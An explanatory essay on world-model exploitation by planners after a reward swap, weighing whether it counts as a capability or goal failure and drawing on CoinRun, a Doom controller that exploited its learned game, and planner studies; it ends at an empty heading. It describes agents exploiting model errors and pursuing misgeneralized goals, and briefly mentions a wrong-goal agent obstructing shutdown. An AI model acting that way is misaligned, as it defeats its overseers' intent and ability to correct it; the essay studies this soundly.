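# World-model exploitation after a reward swap: goal failure, capability failure or neither?

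## Planners, world models and the two ways a trained system can fail

In model-based planning, a robot or software agent learns to predict what its actions will lead to, then searches those predictions for a course of action that scores well. Because prediction and scoring are separate, engineers can train the predictive model once and then give the agent new tasks by changing only the scoring rule. But no learned model predicts everything correctly. Under a new scoring rule, the search may settle on a plan that scores well only because the model is wrong about its effects, and the plan then fails or does damage when the agent carries it out. Researchers call this model exploitation.

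AI safety researchers usually sort the failures of trained systems into capability failures, where the system loses its competence in unfamiliar conditions, and goal failures, where it stays competent but pursues something nobody intended. Goal failures worry them more. A planner that skillfully pursues its assigned objective but relies on a false prediction doesn't obviously fit either category, and few authors have explicitly classified it.

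### How a planner chooses actions

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with agents and rewards. At each time step the world is in some state, such as where the robot stands and which doors are open. The agent takes an action, the state changes, perhaps partly by chance, and a reward function assigns the step a number. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as possible over time. Later rewards are usually discounted, so a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines the discounted return of a run in the standard form, as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that is three steps away is worth 0.9³, or 0.729. Discounting also limits how far ahead it makes sense to look. The effective horizon, 1/(1-γ), is a rough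 measure of that distance and equals ten steps at γ = 0.9.

A world model is a learned model that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that people also use the term for video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict observations and actions together. The narrow sense, also called a "transition model", is the one that matters for planning. Training such a model requires no rewards, only records of what happened after each action.

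A planner proposes sequences of actions, runs each one through the world model to predict a future, scores that future, and keeps the best sequence. A popular version, the cross-entropy method, does this in rounds. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) studied planners that draw 300 random action sequences, pick the 30 with the highest predicted reward, shift the sampling distribution towards those 30, and draw again. After 30 rounds and 9,000 candidates, the planner returns the average of the final distribution as its plan.

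Any such plan has an imagined return, which is the discounted reward the world model predicts for it, and a true return, which is the discounted reward the agent earns by carrying it out. The planner ranks plans by imagined return because only that is available before acting. The two returns can differ greatly. Tian and colleagues call plans "adversarial" when they reach the goal in the model's prediction but miss it in execution.

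Few systems execute a whole plan without observing the results along the way. In model predictive control, as *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes it, the agent executes only the first action or first few actions of the plan, observes the result, and plans again from there. Replanning corrects many small errors before they add up, but it helps much less when the first visible sign of an error is a broken object.

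All of this rests on an assumption that control theorists call certainty equivalence. According to Zhu, the common approach is to treat the learned model as an approximation to the true environment and optimize accordingly. More careful methods also account for uncertainty in the predictions, but the plain version has no term for the possibility that the model may be wrong in a given situation.

### Keeping the model and swapping the reward

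*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines an environment as a decision problem without its reward function, and a task as a decision problem without its transition model. Swapping the reward therefore poses a new task in the same environment, while the planner keeps using its existing world model. According to Zhu, one might expect this to work because the dynamics of the world do not depend on the task once the action is fixed. For example, a glass door is equally brittle whatever the robot has come to fetch.

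Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, carried out a clean reward swap. They trained a world model on three million recorded transitions of a dot moving around two rooms joined by a door, with no reward information in the data. Their planner then steered the dot to chosen positions by minimizing the distance, in the model's internal representation, between the predicted states and the goal. For the next test, they kept the same model without further training, but reversed the sign of that cost and replaced the goal with the position of a pursuing agent, so that the planner steered the dot away from it. The dot escaped its pursuer more effectively than one controlled by HILP, a competing method that also learns without rewards. The other methods in the comparison could not be tested this way because they can only reach the states they are told to reach.

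The approach also works on hardware. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) trained a world model for a robot arm on about 62 hours of video, without labels for reward, task or success. At test time, a photograph of the desired result specified the task, and the planner looked for actions whose predicted outcome came closest to it. The arm ran in two laboratories that do not appear in the training data, and in three tests of simple reaching it came within 4 cm of the target position.

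Not every world model allows this. In *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026) point out that neural world models generally learn representations tied to their training task, and that these transfer badly. They make the predicted reward depend only on a structured, symbolic part of the state, so the model can take on new rewards defined over the same symbols without more experience of the environment.

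Some planners also learn the reward. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes one called PlaNet, which predicts outcomes with a learned transition model and scores them with a learned reward model. Either model can be wrong. When engineers write the new reward explicitly, errors in the reward come only from what they specified badly, and the interesting cases are those in which they specified it well.

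### Losing the skill or losing the goal

Ngo and colleagues informally define the two standard ways a policy (any rule for choosing actions) can fail when it behaved well in training and then meets conditions unlike those of training. In capability misgeneralization, the policy acts incompetently. In goal misgeneralization, it competently advances a high-level goal other than the intended one.

The best-known demonstration of goal failure comes from a platform game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives a reward of 10 and is the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, then tested them on levels where it was in a random accessible place. The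 agents still got past the obstacles as well as before, but they mostly ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. If they had died or got stuck on the way, the researchers would have counted that as a capability failure.

Either "go right" or "go to the wall" would explain the agent's behavior, so Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to tell the two goals apart. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it passed through and kept moving right. The failure arose because nothing in the training levels separated the coin from the end of the level, even though the reward function was correct throughout. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

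The distinction somewhat predates the experiment. Langosco and colleagues credit two 2019 texts as perhaps the first to draw it explicitly: *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, and *2-D Robustness*, a short note by Mikulik that grew out of the same project. Mikulik proposed dividing robustness, which engineers usually treat as a single measure of how well a system keeps working in unfamiliar conditions, into two axes, labeled roughly "capabilities" and "alignment". A system that is weak on the capabilities axis just breaks, while one that is strong on capabilities but weak on alignment, like the CoinRun agent, does something unwanted and does it well.

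Evan Hubinger later illustrated the same idea with a maze example in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. Suppose a system trains on small mazes with a green arrow at the exit, and then faces large mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. It may be unable to solve large mazes. If it can solve them, it may head for either the exit or the arrow, and an observer could not have predicted which from its behavior in training.

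The two axes imply that more robustness isn't always better. Mikulik suggests that for some systems we might prefer complete confusion in a new situation to competent pursuit of the wrong objective, since a sufficiently capable agent with the wrong objective could, for instance, obstruct attempts to shut it down. Much of the concern about goal misgeneralization rests on this difference, so it matters which label a failure gets. Mikulik also concedes that neither axis has an obvious measure, and calls the framing an intuitive one.

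Hubinger and colleagues also introduced the terms inner and outer alignment. They were considering training that produces a system which is itself an optimizer, meaning that it searches through possible plans or outputs for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. Outer alignment is the match between the training objective and what the programmers want. Inner alignment is the match between the objective the trained system pursues and the training objective. CoinRun looks like an inner alignment problem, but only loosely, because Langosco and colleagues say they did not show that their agents contain an internal optimizer.

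A planner fits the definition of an optimizer, and Hubinger and colleagues name planning algorithms as an example. But in a planner with a swapped reward, programmers wrote both the search procedure and the objective. If inner alignment also covers objectives that people give to a system directly, there seems to be no way for the objective the planner pursues to differ from the stated one. One might conclude that an explicit reward fully solves inner alignment.

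### The robot and the glass partition

An invented case challenges that conclusion. A robot moves between loading bays, receives a reward of 1 on arriving at the bay its engineers have specified, and plans with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. Its world model is accurate except that it gives a glass partition a 0.9 chance of being passable, perhaps because glass looks much like open space to a camera. The partition is never passable, and a robot that drives at it breaks the glass and stops there.

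Under the old reward, the robot headed for bay A, three steps away on a route that goes nowhere near the partition. The plan was worth 0.9³ = 0.729 both in the model and in reality. The model already contained the error, but it did not reduce the robot's reward.

Then the engineers swap the reward, so that the agent is rewarded only for reaching bay B, and leave the world model unchanged. Two routes lead to bay B. The short one takes four steps and crosses the partition, so its value under the model is 0.9 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.59. The other follows a corridor for ten steps and has a value of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

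| Reward | Plan | Imagined return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old (bay A) | Direct route, 3 steps | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| New (bay B) | Through the partition, 4 steps | 0.59 | 0 |
| New (bay B) | Along the corridor, 10 steps | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The planner chooses the route through the partition because the model predicts that it is better than the corridor. The corridor is actually the better route to bay B, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines model exploitation as this kind of reversal between predicted and true rankings. A slightly better model would not have changed the choice, because the planner would take the corridor only if the predicted chance of getting through the partition fell below about 0.53. Replanning would not help either, because everything the robot observes before the collision is consistent with the model.

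The partition robot is hard to place on Mikulik's two axes. In the comments under *2-D Robustness*, a reader asked for an example of a capability failure that was not also an objective failure. One reply suggested robots that plan by search, which often do badly by their specified reward in new domains because the search cannot find a good plan. This led to the question of why that would not be an objective failure too, if the objective is "maximize reward". The partition robot is harder to classify than those robots because its search returned the best plan that its predictions allowed, and it sought exactly the reward that its engineers gave it.

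## How planners exploit model errors, and why a new reward exposes them

The partition robot compared two routes, one of which contained a bad prediction. Practical planners compare thousands of plans, and the model is slightly wrong about nearly all of them. Even when the model has no overall bias, ranking plans by predicted score partly ranks them by error, which favors plans whose predicted scores are too high.

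A plan's imagined return equals its true return plus an error. Suppose these errors average zero across all plans. The planner picks the plan with the highest imagined return, which can be high because the true return is high or because the error is. Since it also passes over good plans with large negative errors, the plans it picks have positive errors on average. Tian and colleagues give the same explanation in terms of cost, where some plans have low estimated costs because they are good and others only because the model underestimates their costs.

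Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes it for people who rank options, such as investments, by estimated value. Its simplest example, which the reference entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, has three options, all truly worth zero. The estimates are unbiased, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who picks that option should expect its true value to fall 0.85 short of the estimate.

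The disappointment does no harm in this example, since the other two options were worth no more. When the options differ in value, the decision maker can also pick the wrong one. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper, report that if the true values lie one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 (the original gave 0.22 because of a simulation error) and the best option wins 73% of the time. If they lie three standard deviations apart, the disappointment shrinks to 0.07 and the best option wins 98% of the time. The winner of a search is therefore normally overrated, but it may still be the best option. Model exploitation in the formal sense, a reversed ranking, requires a wrong choice.

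### Ten plans and nine thousand

The more plans a search compares, the larger the biggest error among them is likely to be. For N normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation σ, Nobel (2023), in *Gaussian Extreme Values*, gives an upper bound of σ√(2 ln N) on the expected maximum. The bound is rather loose. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, calculated that for N = 10,000 the bound is 4.29σ and the exact value is 3.85σ. They advise against using the bound as an approximation unless N is enormous.

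| Plans compared | Ceiling, σ√(2 ln N) | Expected largest error, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5σ | 0.85σ |
| 10 | 2.1σ | 1.5σ |
| 9,000 | 4.3σ | 3.8σ |

The last row matches the planner that Tian and colleagues studied. It examines 900 times as many candidates as a search over ten plans, but the expected largest error is only about two and a half times as large. Still, if the true returns of the reasonable plans all lie within about σ of one another, an error of 3.8σ can easily determine which plan is chosen.

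In practice the errors are not independent, partly because plans overlap. Every route through the glass partition relies on the same mistaken probability of 0.9. A lemma in *Sharp threshold for alignment of graph databases with Gaussian weights* (2020) splits each of N equally correlated normal variables into a shared part and a separate part. For plan errors, the shared part shifts every score equally, so it cannot help one plan beat another, and only the separate parts make the maximum grow with N. If 90% of the variance is shared, the expected largest error among 9,000 plans falls from 3.8σ to about 1.2σ.

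The cross-entropy method also makes the candidates' errors dependent in a way that worsens the problem. It draws each new round of candidates near the top-scoring plans of the previous round, whose errors probably raised their scores. Nobel's ceiling holds for dependent errors too, but only if each error on its own is normal with mean zero. Errors in later rounds no longer meet that condition, so the planner may exceed the ceiling.

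Tian and colleagues measured this drift on Wall, a task in which an agent must pass through a door between two rooms. They executed 50 candidates from a given round and compared their predicted and true costs. When two candidates in round 10 differed in predicted cost, on average 85% of that difference also appeared in their true costs. By round 20 the figure was 44%, so the planner was choosing mostly on the basis of model error, and its success rate was falling.

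Reinforcement learning researchers also call the effect "planner overfitting", by analogy with a statistical model so flexible that it fits the noise in its data. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) use the term in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* for behavior that has adapted to errors in the model. They proved that if a planner may choose only from a restricted set of policies, its loss relative to the best possible policy is at most the sum of two terms. The first is the loss due to the restriction itself, and the second is twice the largest gap between imagined and true return for any policy in the set. Enlarging the set can only lower the first term and raise the second.

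Their bound on the second term applies when the model comes from counting which states followed each action. The bound grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of policies, much as σ√(2 ln N) does, and shrinks with the square root of the number of observations per action. Planning less far ahead is one way to restrict the set of policies. Arumugam and colleagues reproduced an earlier result by Jiang and colleagues in small random problems with ten states. When the true discount factor was 0.99, planners with intermediate discount factors did best, and the best discount factor rose as more data made the model more accurate.

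### A controller that cheated in a learned game

The phrase "model exploitation" became standard only after 2018. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* traces it partly to *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which describes an example. The agent in that paper played a scenario from the shooter game Doom in which monsters across a room throw fireballs at it. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

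Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 runs of an agent acting at random in a game. They trained a world model on these runs to predict the next frame, in compressed form, and whether the agent would die. Inside this learned version of the game, they trained a small controller with 1,088 parameters. The controller is a fixed policy, so it does not search for a plan at every step. But an evolutionary algorithm selected it for long survival in the learned game, and that selection favors exploiting model errors, as a planner's search does.

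In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the monsters from firing in some runs. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller could make it disappear by moving in a certain way. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such policies usually lead to states unlike the training data, where the model is wrong. They also say the controller could read the model's internal state, which made the model's weaknesses easier to find.

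To remedy this, they made the learned game more random. The model predicts a probability distribution over next frames, and a "temperature" setting controls how widely the game samples from it. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each one 100 times in the real game.

| Temperature | Average score in the learned game | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
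| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers scored almost perfectly in the learned game, but in the real game they scored slightly below the random-play average of 210. At 1.15, the learned game was harder than the real one, and the controller beat the previous best score of 820, though its results varied widely between runs. At 1.30, the average in the real game fell to 753, just enough to solve the task, but the results varied much less.

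The result at the lowest temperature is weaker evidence of cheating than the magic fireballs, which depended on what the controller did. Ha and Schmidhuber attribute that result to "mode collapse": the model kept predicting that no monster would shoot, whatever the agent did. Any controller would have scored well there, so the score reflects a useless simulation more than an exploit.

### What changes with the reward

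Ha and Schmidhuber's controller exploited errors in its world model while its objective stayed the same, so exploitation doesn't require a new reward. A reward swap changes which errors matter, often to ones that nobody has had a chance to correct.

An agent that keeps training its model on new experience tends to correct the errors its planner exploits. If the model overrates a route, the planner sends the agent there, the agent records what happens, and the next round of training includes that record. Ha and Schmidhuber recommend a loop of this kind for harder tasks. But the loop mainly corrects errors that affect plans for the current reward. Once engineers freeze the model and change the reward, the planner can exploit an error that didn't affect its earlier plans.

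In the partition example, the robot's route to bay A doesn't depend on p, the probability the model assigns to the glass being passable. Under the new reward, p changes the route only if it exceeds 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, because p × 0.9⁴ is then greater than the corridor's 0.9¹⁰. A model with p = 0.5 is badly wrong about the glass but still sends the robot down the corridor. At p = 0.55, the robot drives into the partition and loses the 0.35 it would have earned by taking the corridor. The threshold also depends on the corridor's length. If the corridor took 20 steps instead of ten, p = 0.19 would be enough to cause the crash.

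Random problems generated by Arumugam and colleagues suggest that few policies can be optimal under any one reward. A problem with ten states and two actions has 1,024 deterministic policies. For a fixed reward and a discount factor of 0.99, their fitted estimate implies that only about 20 of these were optimal under at least one of the transition functions they generated. A different reward would generally produce a different set of such policies, and different model errors could then change the planner's choice.

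The training data can make the new errors larger. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Parthasarathy, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) points out that world models typically learn from recordings of experts, whereas a planner picks whatever actions improve its objective, even ones an expert wouldn't take. The planner often reaches states that the recordings rarely or never contain, where small errors accumulate as the model predicts further ahead. The recorded experts were pursuing some objective, so a new reward is likely to widen the mismatch. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) notes that some dynamics, including physical contact between objects, appear only under specific behaviors. If the route to bay A never passes the glass, the robot's data may contain no collisions with it.

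To address missing data, Parthasarathy and colleagues let the planner propose actions, ran those actions in an accurate simulator, and trained the model further on the results. With a cross-entropy planner and no replanning, success rose from 78% to 90% on Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, but fell from 90% to 62% on a maze task. With replanning, it stayed at 92% on Push-T and rose from 90% to 96% in the maze. Missing data therefore seems to be only part of the explanation, since otherwise the extra training should have helped in every case.

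A model can also lack information about states that appeared often in its training data. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* mentions the value equivalence principle, which Grimm and colleagues introduced in 2020. Under this principle, two models are equivalent if they produce the same updates to the estimated values of states, where an update combines the immediate reward with the discounted value of what comes next. This lets a model leave out detail that is irrelevant to one task, but it follows from the definition that a model built only to reproduce the old values may also leave out distinctions that matter under the new reward. Suppose bays B and C are equally far from bay A. A model that confuses B with C still gives both the correct value while A is the target, but it can send the robot to C once B becomes the target.

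If the planner uses a learned reward model, as PlaNet does, engineers must replace that too, because it would keep predicting the old reward. They can train a new one, which requires examples labeled with the new reward, or write a formula that scores the world model's predicted states. A formula can use only the information those states contain, and it may have to score predicted states that could never occur. Some planners also use learned estimates of the value of future states, which engineers must replace as well because they depend on the old reward.

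### Frozen models with new goals

Tian and colleagues tested publicly released world models on many goals without retraining them. Only the target of the planner's cost function changed, not its form, so this is a mild kind of swap. Each problem had its own starting position and goal image. The planner ran its full 30 rounds, and the agent then carried out the plan without replanning. The agent succeeded on 39% of 148 problems in Wall and 77% of 200 in TwoRoom, both navigation tasks, and on 64% of 200 in Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube.

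The imagined results showed little sign of the failures. During the search, the predicted cost fell by a factor of 30 to 200 on all three tasks. The predicted final states also looked realistic. For all but one of the adversarial plans on Wall, and 95% of those on Cube, the predicted final state was as close to the training data as a real image would be. Replanning on Cube raised success only from 64% to 70%.

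Tian and colleagues found the error responsible for the planner's failures on Wall. In the training images the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the recorded positions showed it moving only one. The model learned both rates and passed the usual validation test, yet it predicted only half the change in position that an action would cause. The planner exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large. Training the model further on corrected positions raised success from 39% to 82%, while the same training on the original positions barely helped. This is good evidence that the planner failed because it exploited a particular model error, not simply because the goals were too hard.

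New goals don't always lead to exploitation. With one of the same world models, the cross-entropy planner solved 92% of problems on Push-T and all of them in a maze, and it never lost a solution it had found earlier in the search. A swap can also succeed when it changes more than the target, as when Sobal and colleagues reversed the sign of their dot's cost and it fled from a pursuer. The training data covered movement around both rooms, which may explain why the model remained useful when the dot had to flee.

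Maes and colleagues changed the environment instead of the reward, altering the color, size or shape of objects in Push-T and measuring how often planning still succeeded. The LeWM model solved 50.8% of problems with nothing changed. Its success rate dropped to 12% when they recolored the agent or changed the shape of the block, and to 6% when they recolored the background. The success rate of another model, PLDM, fell by similar amounts after most changes, but not when the agent's shape changed. DINO-WM, which uses a pretrained image encoder, solved only 20% of problems with nothing changed. Its success rate fell little when the agent or the block changed color, but dropped to 4% when the agent changed size.

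These baselines are far below the success rates in the main comparison by Maes and colleagues, where LeWM reached 94% and DINO-WM 92% on Push-T, so the drops within the test are more informative than the absolute numbers. The test also isn't direct evidence about reward swaps, since a new reward doesn't change the block's color. But it shows how quickly planning can deteriorate outside the training conditions, and a new reward can also lead a planner outside them. The main comparison included TD-MPC2, which plans with learned reward and value predictions and reached only 12% on Push-T when trained on the same expert recordings. Maes and colleagues suspect that it chose actions unlike those in the recordings, which led its model to make wrong predictions.

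A dangerous model can be hard to spot in advance from its prediction error. Maes and colleagues planned on 256 trajectories in each of four settings, ranging from the expert recordings used in training to random behavior with altered objects. Average prediction error rose as the settings became less familiar, but within each setting the errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped. The partition example shows how this can happen. Two models that predict a 0.5 and a 0.55 chance of getting through the glass have almost the same prediction error, but only one of them sends the robot into the glass.

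## The case for calling it a capability failure

Correcting one prediction would fix the partition robot. If the engineers change the predicted chance of getting through the glass from 0.9 to its true value of 0, the same planner with the same reward takes the corridor and earns 0.35. They can leave the reward alone because it already describes what they want, a robot at bay B. If the robot's goal is the reward in its code, then the crash is a capability failure, because the goal is correct and the robot is wrong only about whether it can get through the glass.

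The robot's training also supports calling this a capability failure. The CoinRun agent learned from rewards, and what it learned fitted both "go right" and "get the coin". The partition robot learned only to predict, which required no rewards, and engineers specified its goal afterwards, so it could not have learned the wrong goal. Its predictor was wrong about something it had little data on, which is a common failure in machine learning. The argument is weaker for planners that also learn their reward or value estimates, because those estimates can generalize badly too.

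### Would a better model help?

Ngo and colleagues explain why the kind of misgeneralization matters using the example of a planner that, like PlaNet, learns separate transition and reward models. They argue that improving the transition model would probably reduce capability misgeneralization. But if the reward model is systematically biased, a better transition model could increase goal misgeneralization, because the planner would pursue the wrong goal more competently. Measures that usually improve generalization may therefore be useless or harmful when the goal is wrong.

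They don't offer this as a way to classify failures or apply it to model exploitation or hand-written rewards. But it suggests a test, which is to correct the world model while keeping the reward fixed and see whether the agent does better or worse by the standard its engineers intended. An improvement points to a capability failure, but if the agent does worse, the reward is more likely the problem.

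The correction raises the partition robot's true return from 0 to 0.35. Another robot might have a learned reward model that mistakenly rewards it for parking in front of a fire exit, and a world model that mistakenly predicts that the door on the way there is locked. It finds no route to the exit, so it stays where it is. For this robot, correcting the prediction about the door leads it to drive over and block the exit.

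The test can mislead when the correction is only partial. Lowering the estimate for the glass doesn't prevent the crash if the estimate stays above 0.53. A partial correction can also do harm when the reward is right. Suppose an automatic door stands in front of the glass and always opens, but the model gives it only a 0.5 chance of opening. The short route then has a predicted value of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.30, and the robot takes the corridor. If the engineers correct only the error about the door, the predicted value rises to 0.59 and the robot drives into the glass. Someone who saw only that a more accurate model led to a worse result might wrongly blame the reward.

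So the correction has to cover all the errors that affect the planner's choice. If the model were right about every plan, imagined and true returns would be equal, and a planner that searched well could do badly only because of its reward. Real models fall short of this. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that if policies may change from one time step to the next, then, trivial cases aside, a model whose ranking of all possible policies differs from the true ranking must reverse the order of some pair.

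Tian and colleagues found one correction that helped and one that didn't. They measured how often a planner's final plan failed on problems it had solved earlier in the same search. On the TwoRoom navigation task, recalculating statistics in the model's normalization layers cut its validation loss from 0.066 to 0.012, but this failure rate rose slightly, from 7% to 10%. On Wall, where they corrected the specific error that the planner was exploiting, the rate fell from 52% to 5%. Further training on the uncorrected data barely helped, so the gain came from the correction itself. By the test, the Wall failures were mostly capability failures, though Tian and colleagues don't use the term.

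Similar-looking failures can have a different cause. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) studied DotWall, another task with two rooms and a doorway. The planner scored predicted states by their distance from the goal in the model's internal representation. It solved 27 of 50 problems, but only 4 of the 23 in which the wall blocked the straight path. Replacing the distance with a learned cost, while keeping the same world model and planner settings, raised these figures to 49 of 50 and 22 of 23. The predictions had been good enough, and the scoring was at fault. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports a similar problem in TwoRoom, where distance in the representation was a poor guide to how far the agent still had to travel.

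It would still be odd to say the DotWall planner had the wrong goal. Its scoring favored states near the right destination but didn't consistently reward the detour through the doorway. The test can identify the faulty component, but showing that a scoring fault amounts to a wrong goal requires a further argument.

Engineers can also compensate for a faulty model by changing the planner's objective. Tian and colleagues left the faulty Wall model as it was and added a penalty to the planner's cost function. A small network estimated the total action needed to get from each predicted state to the next, and the penalty applied to plans whose actions didn't match that estimate. Success rose from 39% to 76%, close to what the corrected model achieved. This repair is compatible with the capability view because the penalty contains no information about where the agent should go. It only makes the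 planner avoid predictions that don't fit the planned actions. Classifying failures by the component that engineers changed would nevertheless make this one a goal failure.

### How quickly the robot could learn

A stricter definition is a bigger problem for the capability view. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines goal misgeneralization as occurring when a system in a test setting is capable of the intended goal, but its behavior is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. Shah, Varma and colleagues added the capability requirement to the definition by Langosco and colleagues. If a system is not capable of the intended goal, they call the result a "capability generalization failure".

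Whether the partition robot's failure is a capability failure therefore depends on what "capable" means. Shah and colleagues count a system as capable of a task in a given setting if it can be "quickly tuned" to do the task well there, compared with learning it from scratch. Tuning might mean rewording a prompt or training on a small amount of data. They stress that the definition is provisional and hope others will improve it.

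Under this definition, the robot's capability depends on how it would do after a little tuning, even though it now breaks the glass every time it sets out for bay B. Suppose the world model estimates the chance of passing by counting successes and failures, and its 0.9 has the weight of ten observations, nine of them successes. After k collisions the estimate is 9/(10 + k), which first drops below 0.53 at the seventh collision. If the 0.9 had the weight of only one observation, a single collision would be enough, and if it had the weight of 100, the robot would need 70.

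Even 70 collisions are few compared with the data needed to train a world model from scratch. Sobal and colleagues used three million transitions to train one for a dot that they steered around two rooms. So the robot probably counts as capable of reaching bay B, in which case its crash is not a capability generalization failure. The same may be true of the Wall planner, because the network that nearly doubled its success trained in four and a half minutes and had at most 4.3% as many parameters as the world model's predictor.

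This doesn't make the crash a goal failure, because the robot's behavior must also be consistent with some other goal. Shah and colleagues require only that the behavior perform another task well, and the robot does reach the glass efficiently. But they also describe a misgeneralized goal as one that leads to good performance in training, and driving at the glass would have earned nothing under the old reward. Unless some other goal fits, the crash is neither a goal failure nor a capability failure under their definitions. Shah and colleagues also assume the same scoring function in training and testing. A reward swap replaces that function, so any verdict about the robot applies their framework outside its assumptions.

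A defender of the capability view can appeal to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), from which Shah and colleagues adapted the definition. That paper accepts tuning as evidence of capability only if the tuning draws on capabilities "latent in the model rather than adding new capabilities". The robot's model does not represent the glass as solid, so the collisions add something new. This argument works only if learning one fact counts as gaining a capability, which is doubtful because the robot steers and searches for routes exactly as it did before.

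A better objection is that even quick tuning may come too late. Ngo and colleagues raise this concern about systems that keep training after deployment, since training may not correct unwanted behavior before it causes unacceptable harm. A robot that would learn to avoid collisions by its seventh could still injure someone in its first.

Shah and colleagues give an example of such late learning. In their Tree Gridworld, an agent earns reward by chopping trees, which grow back more slowly when fewer are left. The agent learns continuously, and at first it was so bad at chopping that the forest stayed nearly full. Once it became competent, it usually cut down every tree, then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent still cut down all the trees, and they could not grow back.

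They classify this as goal misgeneralization because, until then, chopping as fast as possible had fitted the agent's experience as well as chopping sustainably. But one could also say that the agent hadn't yet learned what happens when trees become scarce, much as the partition robot didn't know about glass. If their classification is right, ignorance of the consequences doesn't by itself rule out a goal failure.

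Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose a definition that favors the capability view. They developed it mainly for language models, but it also applies to planners. A model is able to do a task if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at that task, which they loosely call "trying". One test of trying is whether the output changes when something relevant to the task changes and stays the same when something irrelevant does. The partition robot would change its route if the engineers moved bay B, but presumably not if they repainted the floor. It is therefore trying to reach bay B, and since it fails every time, it lacks the ability.

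This verdict assumes that the world model is part of the robot, not a background condition the engineers may vary. Harding and Sharadin suggest that whatever stays fixed across evaluations should count as part of the model. In a reward swap, the world model stays fixed while the reward changes, so by their rule the false prediction belongs to the robot. The verdict also depends on how we describe the task. The robot can't reach bay B, but it may reliably reach "whichever bay the engineers name" if B is the only one behind glass.

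### Skilled search with false predictions

The main objection to the capability view is that the robot's behavior is neither random nor broken. Shah and colleagues illustrate the usual contrast between capability and goal failures with an agent trained to visit colored spheres in the correct order, which it could learn by following an expert bot. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which they call capability misgeneralization. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that always took the wrong order, the agent skillfully followed it and collected repeated penalties, even though doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1.

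The partition robot looks more like the second agent. It drives efficiently to the one place where its model is badly wrong, and a robot that had simply broken down would probably never get there. The plans that Tian and colleagues examined are just as precise. They could compare a failed final plan with an earlier successful one on 61 Wall problems and 21 Cube problems, and in all 82 the model assigned the failed plan the lower cost. On Cube, only 3% of the planned actions fell outside the range of the training data. Most failures there came from sequences of ordinary actions whose effects the model predicted wrongly. Calling this incompetence seems to miss its distinctive feature, which is that the search found the model's flaw.

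The reply is that the search is skilled but is not aimed at finding flaws. The planner's objective does not reward wrong predictions about glass. The search selects these errors because they raise predicted scores, and if the engineers correct the error, the robot takes the corridor. Similarly, a navigator who plots a perfect course on a chart that omits a reef will still run aground, and we would blame the chart, not conclude that the navigator wanted to hit the reef. Acting competently takes both good search and good predictions, and the robot has only good search.

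In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind draw a related distinction based on what a system knows. They call it misalignment when an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and a mistake when the system didn't know that its outputs would lead to the harm. Their example of a mistake is an agent running a power grid that overloads a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. The partition robot closely resembles this agent, and the remedies they list for mistakes include improving the system's capabilities. They use "know" broadly enough to cover even an "instinctive" bias, but the robot's model gives only a 0.1 chance that the glass will stop it and need not represent the damage at all.

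Other definitions are too loose to settle the question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains goal misgeneralization as drawing "incorrect general lessons" from training data. Taken literally, that would include the lesson that glass is usually passable. But the passage is about how models acquire unwanted goals, and its example is the CoinRun agent, so the lessons are presumably about what to pursue.

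The reply works as long as the robot's goal is the reward in its code. But the planner compares plans by their imagined return, not by the reward they will actually earn, and the route through the glass had the highest imagined return.

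## The case for calling it a goal failure

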